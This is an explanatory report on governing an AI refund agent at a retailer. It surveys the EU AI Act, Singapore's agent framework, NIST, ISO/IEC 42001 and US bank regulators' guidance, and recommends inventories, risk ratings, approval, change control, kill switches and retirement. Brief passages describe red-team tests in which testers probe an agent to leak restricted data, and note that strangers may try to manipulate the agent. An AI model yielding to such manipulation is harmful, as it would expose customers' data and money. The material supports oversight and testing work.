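To claim on such a policy, or to answer a customer's lawyer, the retailer needs records that staff made before the failure, when the agent was working well and the effort could seem pointless. These records should show what the refund agent was for, how it performed in tests, who approved it and what has changed since. Several laws and standards describe what to decide and record, but few of them bind a retailer that uses a refund agent.

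### The main rules and standards

The EU AI Act is binding law, but most of its duties for deployers concern high-risk systems. Singapore's framework for AI agents is voluntary. IMDA launched it in January 2026 and issued the current version, 1.5, in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. It covers limiting risks in advance, making people accountable, technical controls, and informing and training users. It doesn't settle who pays for an agent's mistakes. *Singapore unveils new framework to rein in risks of autonomous AI agents*, in The Business Times, reports that the minister responsible thought it too early to decide this, but said consumer protection law still applies.

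NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is also voluntary. It divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" means setting policies and responsibilities, "map" means describing the system and the people it affects, "measure" means testing and tracking its risks, and "manage" means deciding what to do about them. NIST breaks these functions down into 72 outcomes, such as having a working inventory of AI systems. NIST doesn't certify compliance, and organisations can choose the outcomes that suit them.

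ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews it uses to run its AI. The organisation must assess risks and effects on people, audit itself, and correct the faults it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation must justify leaving any of them out. An independent auditor can then certify the organisation. The certificate covers how the organisation manages AI, not how well any product works, so a certified retailer could still have an agent that makes the same payment twice.

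US regulators revised their guidance for banks in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* doesn't apply to retailers, but they can borrow two ideas from it: an inventory of models and independent review.

### From purchase to launch

These documents differ in legal force but set out many of the same steps, which the table applies to the retailer. The documents let each organisation choose who decides, so the table's second column is only a suggestion.

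| Step | Who decides | Evidence | Where the step comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Technology manager | Contracts, expense claims, staff survey | NIST, Singapore's framework, US bank guidance |
| Named owner | Managing director | Who already answers for refunds | NIST, ISO/IEC 42001, Singapore's framework |
| Risk rating | Finance manager | The agent's data, permissions and largest plausible loss | NIST, ISO/IEC 42001, Singapore's framework |
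| Approval | Managing director | Test results and a list of remaining risks | NIST, Singapore's framework |
| Change control | Owner, or managing director for large changes | Repeated tests | NIST, ISO/IEC 42001, Singapore's framework |
| Incident response | Owner | Logs, alerts and complaints | NIST, Singapore's framework, AI Act for high-risk systems |
| Stopping the agent | Any clerk on duty | One credible sign of harm | NIST, Singapore's framework, AI Act for high-risk systems |
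| Retirement | Owner | Cost, error rate, supplier's plans | NIST, Singapore's framework |

An inventory entry can fit on one page and should give the agent's purpose, supplier, model version, data, tools, payment limit and owner. Finding every system to list is harder. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* points out that existing suppliers may add AI functions without any change to their contracts, so the retailer should also ask its email and accounting software suppliers about AI functions. A complete list also shows which agents might work against each other. In one of IMDA's examples, a customer support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while another agent blocks refunds above a threshold.

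The head of customer service is the natural owner of the retailer's agent. A technology manager can keep the agent running but shouldn't have to decide how many wrongful refusals are acceptable. IMDA describes how the professional services firm PwC divided the work for an agent that drafts reports. The agent's owner confirms that its purpose is appropriate and that people supervise it. A technology risk team advises on controls, the developers maintain the agent and watch for changes to the model, and staff check each draft before using it. The retailer should also name a deputy so that its agent still has an owner when the head of customer service leaves.

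The risk rating combines how bad a failure would be with how likely it is. The refund agent reads customers' addresses and makes payments that are hard to reverse, so its failures would be fairly serious. They are less likely because it follows a written procedure. But it reads messages from strangers, who may try to manipulate it, and the retailer can see little of how the supplier's software works. IMDA treats both as reasons to expect more failures.

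An AI system's risk depends less on how advanced the model is than on what the system can do. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, told its examiners that a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting (Greenberg Traurig, *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems*, 2026).

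Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes the OCC's four example tiers. The lowest covers tools that people fully control and that expose no customer or financial data, and the highest covers systems with significant autonomy that can affect customers or finances. An agent that pays up to $200 under fixed rules is hard to place, because it handles customers' money but each loss is small. The OCC sets no scoring formula, so choosing a tier for such an agent requires judgement.

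Rating an AI agent is useful only if the rating changes how the organisation treats it. The drug company MSD sorts agents into five levels. Agents at the lowest levels go through a quick review, and those at the middle levels go through an impact assessment. Those at higher levels may need testing and a review by the company's software architects. MSD is also building software that enforces its rules while agents run, and it won't enable the higher levels until that software is in place.

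The person who wants to launch the agent shouldn't set its rating. The Federal Reserve recommends "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough influence to get things changed. A small retailer may employ nobody with all three, but its finance manager has the independence and influence, and could pay an outside specialist for technical advice.

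Before approving the agent, the managing director should see how it performed on the retailer's own requests and what happened when testers tried to make it break its limits. IMDA describes such a test at the property company City Developments, where testers used seven accounts with different access rights across four areas of the business. They asked increasingly indirect questions from the restricted accounts about off-limits information, such as one hotel's quarterly revenue, and compared the answers with those authorised users received. The retailer's testers could log in as one customer and try to get another customer's address.

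Singapore released a starter kit for testing agents in October 2026. The kit checks which tools an agent uses, what data it accesses and what decisions it makes (Chee, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*, 2026). On the same day, the government announced an accreditation scheme for AI testing firms (AsiaOne, *'No single safeguard is sufficient'*, 2026). Accreditation could help small companies, which often can't judge a tester's competence.

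Approval should come with conditions and a written statement of the risk that remains, for example 20 wrong decisions a day and no single loss above $200. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, first released programming agents only to its own employees, on lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. During this period it set up central logging and further controls, and then it began extending the release to other agencies. The managing director can also decide against an agent, because a fixed procedure suits some tasks better, such as a retailer's refund for an unopened kettle returned within a week.

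### Changes after launch

Change control is the procedure for testing and approving a change before it reaches a live system. IMDA suggests that a new model, a change in the business, a decline in performance or a new legal requirement should each trigger a review. It also suggests sorting changes by risk, as the table does for the refund agent.

| Change | Category | Check at the retailer |
|---|---|---|
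| A new line in the instructions | Minor | Rerun 200 past requests |
| A new version of the model | Material | Repeat all the tests done for the original approval |
| A higher payment limit | Material | New risk rating and approval |
| The agent starts to decide which reports of electric shocks are urgent | Critical | Full risk assessment before any live use |

Treating changes to an agent's instructions as minor is risky. In the toaster example, one added line made the agent refund the wrong item, and a similar line made Anthropic's programming agent perform worse. Rerunning the tests costs little, so the retailer should do it after every edit.

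Several small changes can also add up to a large one. Three increases of 50% would take the payment limit from $200 to $675, though each might seem modest to the person approving it. The retailer should compare each proposed limit with the one it originally assessed.

Documents need version control too. Cyber Sierra, a company in Singapore, built an agent that fills in security questionnaires, and found that it gave inaccurate answers when the files contained expired versions of a document. The developers recorded each document's version and expiry date, and made the software retrieve only current versions. The same step would keep the refund agent from using last year's 30-day limit, if someone enters the right dates.

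The supplier can make changes that the retailer never gets to review. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that the OCC thinks validating a system once may not be enough if its behaviour changes through model updates, new prompts or other companies' modifications. An approval should therefore expire, perhaps after a year, even if the retailer knows of no change.

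### Incidents and the authority to stop

An agent can alter records, send customers false information or make unauthorised payments without a break-in or outage, so security staff may not notice. The retailer's incident plan should therefore specify what clerks should report and to whom. If a clerk reports a double refund, the owner should hold further payments on the affected orders, save the logs, look for other customers refunded twice and inform the supplier. The owner should restart those payments only after the repaired software passes a test with a deliberately slowed payment service.

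IMDA suggests that organisations leave low-priority alerts for a scheduled review, but halt the agent after more serious ones until a person has assessed the problem. In the worst cases, the organisation may have to shut the agent down and use a substitute.

Any clerk on duty should be able to pause payments, but only the owner should be able to restart them. Stopping by mistake usually does much less harm than carrying on by mistake. If the retailer's 1,000 daily requests arrive over ten hours, a needless one-hour pause delays about 100 customers. The repeated $200 payments described earlier would cost $180,000 in half an hour. Managers shouldn't penalise a clerk for an honest false alarm, or the next clerk may hesitate.

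The retailer also needs a way to work without the agent. Two clerks couldn't handle 1,000 requests a day by hand, so they would have to deal with safety reports first and let ordinary refunds wait. Switching the agent off for practice twice a year would keep up the clerks' skills and might reveal, for example, that the off switch closes the chat window but leaves queued payments running.

### Retirement

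The retailer may replace the agent because it costs too much, makes too many errors or runs on a model the supplier is withdrawing. The owner should have clerks finish any open cases. The technology manager should cancel the agent's access tokens and delete its identity, because a forgotten token could be as dangerous as the one at PocketOS. The retailer should also check which other programs still send work to the agent, or customers' messages may again end up in a queue that nobody reads.

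An organisation should remove most of the personal details from an agent's logs and keep the logs after the agent is retired, because a customer in the EU may have three years to sue over a defective product.

Organisations often retire an older system when they introduce an agent. Dayos switched off its old system for technology requests within 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. A retailer that cancelled its old refund software that quickly would have no fallback if the agent failed during the Christmas rush, so it may be worth paying for both until January.

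### What the EU AI Act requires of deployers

The duties in the European Commission's *Article 26* apply to deployers of high-risk AI systems. Recruitment is one of the high-risk areas, so the example in the table is a retailer whose software ranks job applicants.

| Duty | Example |
|---|---|
| Follow the provider's instructions for use | Don't rank managers with a tool meant for shop assistants |
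| Assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need | Choose a recruiter who can overrule the ranking and has time to read applications |
| Make sure that input data under the deployer's control are relevant and representative | Don't feed the tool application forms from only one region |
| Monitor the system, and suspend it if normal use may create a serious risk | Stop using the ranking if it seems to reject older applicants unfairly, and tell the provider and the authority |
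| Report serious incidents immediately | Tell the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authority |
| Keep automatic logs under the deployer's control for at least six months | Store the rankings and the versions that produced them |
| Inform the people affected | Tell applicants that AI helps to assess them |

Employers must tell staff and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them at work. Public authorities may use only systems registered in an EU database. Banks can meet the general monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law.

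Deployers have more time to prepare than the Act originally gave them. The duties would have applied from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed them on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready and compliance had proved a heavier burden than expected. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*.

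According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the requirements cover stand-alone systems placed on the market before December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if nobody modifies them. A private employer could therefore have a reason to keep an old recruitment tool without major changes, even if a redesigned version would be fairer.

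The refund agent would almost certainly not count as high-risk. Refunds aren't among the listed areas, and the agent isn't a safety component of a product. Under the 2026 regulation, software intended only for purposes such as user assistance, service efficiency or automation doesn't have a safety function. But that could change if the retailer gave the agent new work. It would probably be high-risk if it assessed whether customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, or if it evaluated the clerks' performance.

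Two lighter duties still affect the refund agent if the retailer operates in the EU. Since 2 August 2026, the supplier has had to design the agent so that customers can tell they are dealing with AI. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) lists this among the transparency rules that were not delayed. The retailer must also take measures to support its staff's knowledge of AI. It previously had to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge, but lawmakers softened the duty, partly to spare smaller companies.

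### What US regulators ask of banks

On 17 April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. They expect the new version to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers how a bank develops, tests, monitors and documents its models, including those it buys. A bank would normally validate a model before first use. If it has to use the model sooner, it should tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider restricting its use.

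The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the guidance isn't enforceable, and that examiners won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method based on statistical, economic or financial theory. This excludes simple arithmetic, so Robodebt's division by 26 wouldn't have counted as a model. The agencies also left out generative and agentic AI because it is new and changing quickly. If a bank uses a statistical model to score card payments for fraud and an AI agent to refund disputed ones, the guidance covers only the fraud model. For systems like the agent, the agencies tell banks in a footnote to rely on their general risk management and governance to choose suitable controls.

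Examiners were already asking about such systems. CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reports that in June they wanted banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, and asked whether banks had "kill switches". Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that by October they were asking how banks limit, audit and shut down agents. Both articles rely on unnamed sources.

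The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), its framework for examiners. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new name for AI in general. The framework covers generative and agentic AI and has 16 components under six headings: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. It creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Banks will probably study it anyway, since it shows what an examiner may ask.

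In April the three agencies also promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". It doesn't seem to have appeared by early December. The FDIC published its own request in November that mentions agentic AI, but FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* shows it concerns examinations of banks' information technology.

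### Do such rules change what companies do?

New York City offers some of the best evidence on whether companies comply with AI rules. Since July 2023 the city has enforced Local Law 144, which covers employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. These employers must have an independent auditor test the tool for racial and gender bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

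The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the impact ratio for women is 21 ÷ 30, or 0.7. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The city's law requires employers to publish the ratio but doesn't forbid them to use a tool with a low one.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit results from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because it applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer that publishes nothing may use no such tool, may believe the law doesn't cover it, or may be ignoring the law, and an outsider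 can't tell which.

Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. That could mean the tools were fair, but employers with worse results may have decided that the law didn't apply to them, or stopped using the tool.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in a December 2025 report. The responsible city department relied mainly on complaints and received only two about these tools in two years. Applicants rarely know that software rejected them, so few would think to complain. The department also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

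This is strong evidence that a duty to publish achieves little when companies can decide whether it covers them and nobody checks. It is weaker evidence about binding rules in general, because a law with a clearer scope and active inspectors might work better. Neither the study nor the audit measured whether hiring became fairer. Testing that would require hiring results from before and after the law, and from similar employers outside the city.

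### Binding duties, flexible guidance or less paperwork?

The main argument for binding duties is that companies don't bear all the losses their errors cause. Suppose a safeguard would cost the retailer $20,000 a year, but save it $15,000 and its customers $30,000. The total savings exceed the cost, but a retailer that considers only its own accounts won't buy the safeguard. Binding duties can also protect careful companies from competitors who save money by skipping safeguards.

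Some people in and around banking want more direction from regulators. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticises the April guidance for leaving bankers to sort out agentic AI themselves. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. She warns that these policies could obstruct the oversight that AI-related risks require.

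Supporters of flexible guidance reply that the technology changes too quickly for fixed rules. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative ai isnt a license for inaction* suggests that the agencies excluded generative AI for this reason, but argues that banks must still govern it. European lawmakers had to postpone detailed duties before they took effect, which gives some support to the case for flexibility. Singapore, by contrast, revised its guidance for agents within four months.

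Guidance can also prepare the way for firmer rules. In October 2026 Singapore's government said it was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026). But a careless company can ignore guidance. That matters less in banking, where examiners visit and ask questions, than in retail, where nobody routinely inspects a refund agent.

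A third group complains that paperwork takes the place of real control. Jonathan Gould, head of the OCC, told Congress in December 2025 that the agency was cutting "procedural clutter" and moving away from "arbitrary checklists" (Tunstall, 2025, *Supporting Community Banks, Comments From Comptroller Gould*). Gould was talking about bank supervision in general, but the same problem can arise with AI. Suppose the retailer has 100 staff hours to prepare the refund agent's launch. If forms take 80 hours, staff can grade 400 test cases in the remaining 20, at three minutes each. If forms take only 50, staff can grade 1,000. If neither test found a serious error, the larger would put the true rate of serious errors below about 0.3%, and the smaller only below about 0.75%.

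Replacing checklists with examiners' judgement works only if there are enough experienced examiners. Mondaq's *2025 Wrap-Up Of Supervisory Changes At Federal Banking Agencies* reports that staff cuts have reduced their number.

Some paperwork is also the only evidence that a control works. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) points out that records of approvals and interventions can help show whether human oversight was effective. With a statement of purpose, an organisation can check whether an agent stayed within its authority. A record that a clerk stopped the agent in 40 seconds during last month's drill is much stronger evidence than a policy stating that "staff can stop the agent at any time", and an auditor who doubts the record can ask the clerk to stop the agent again.
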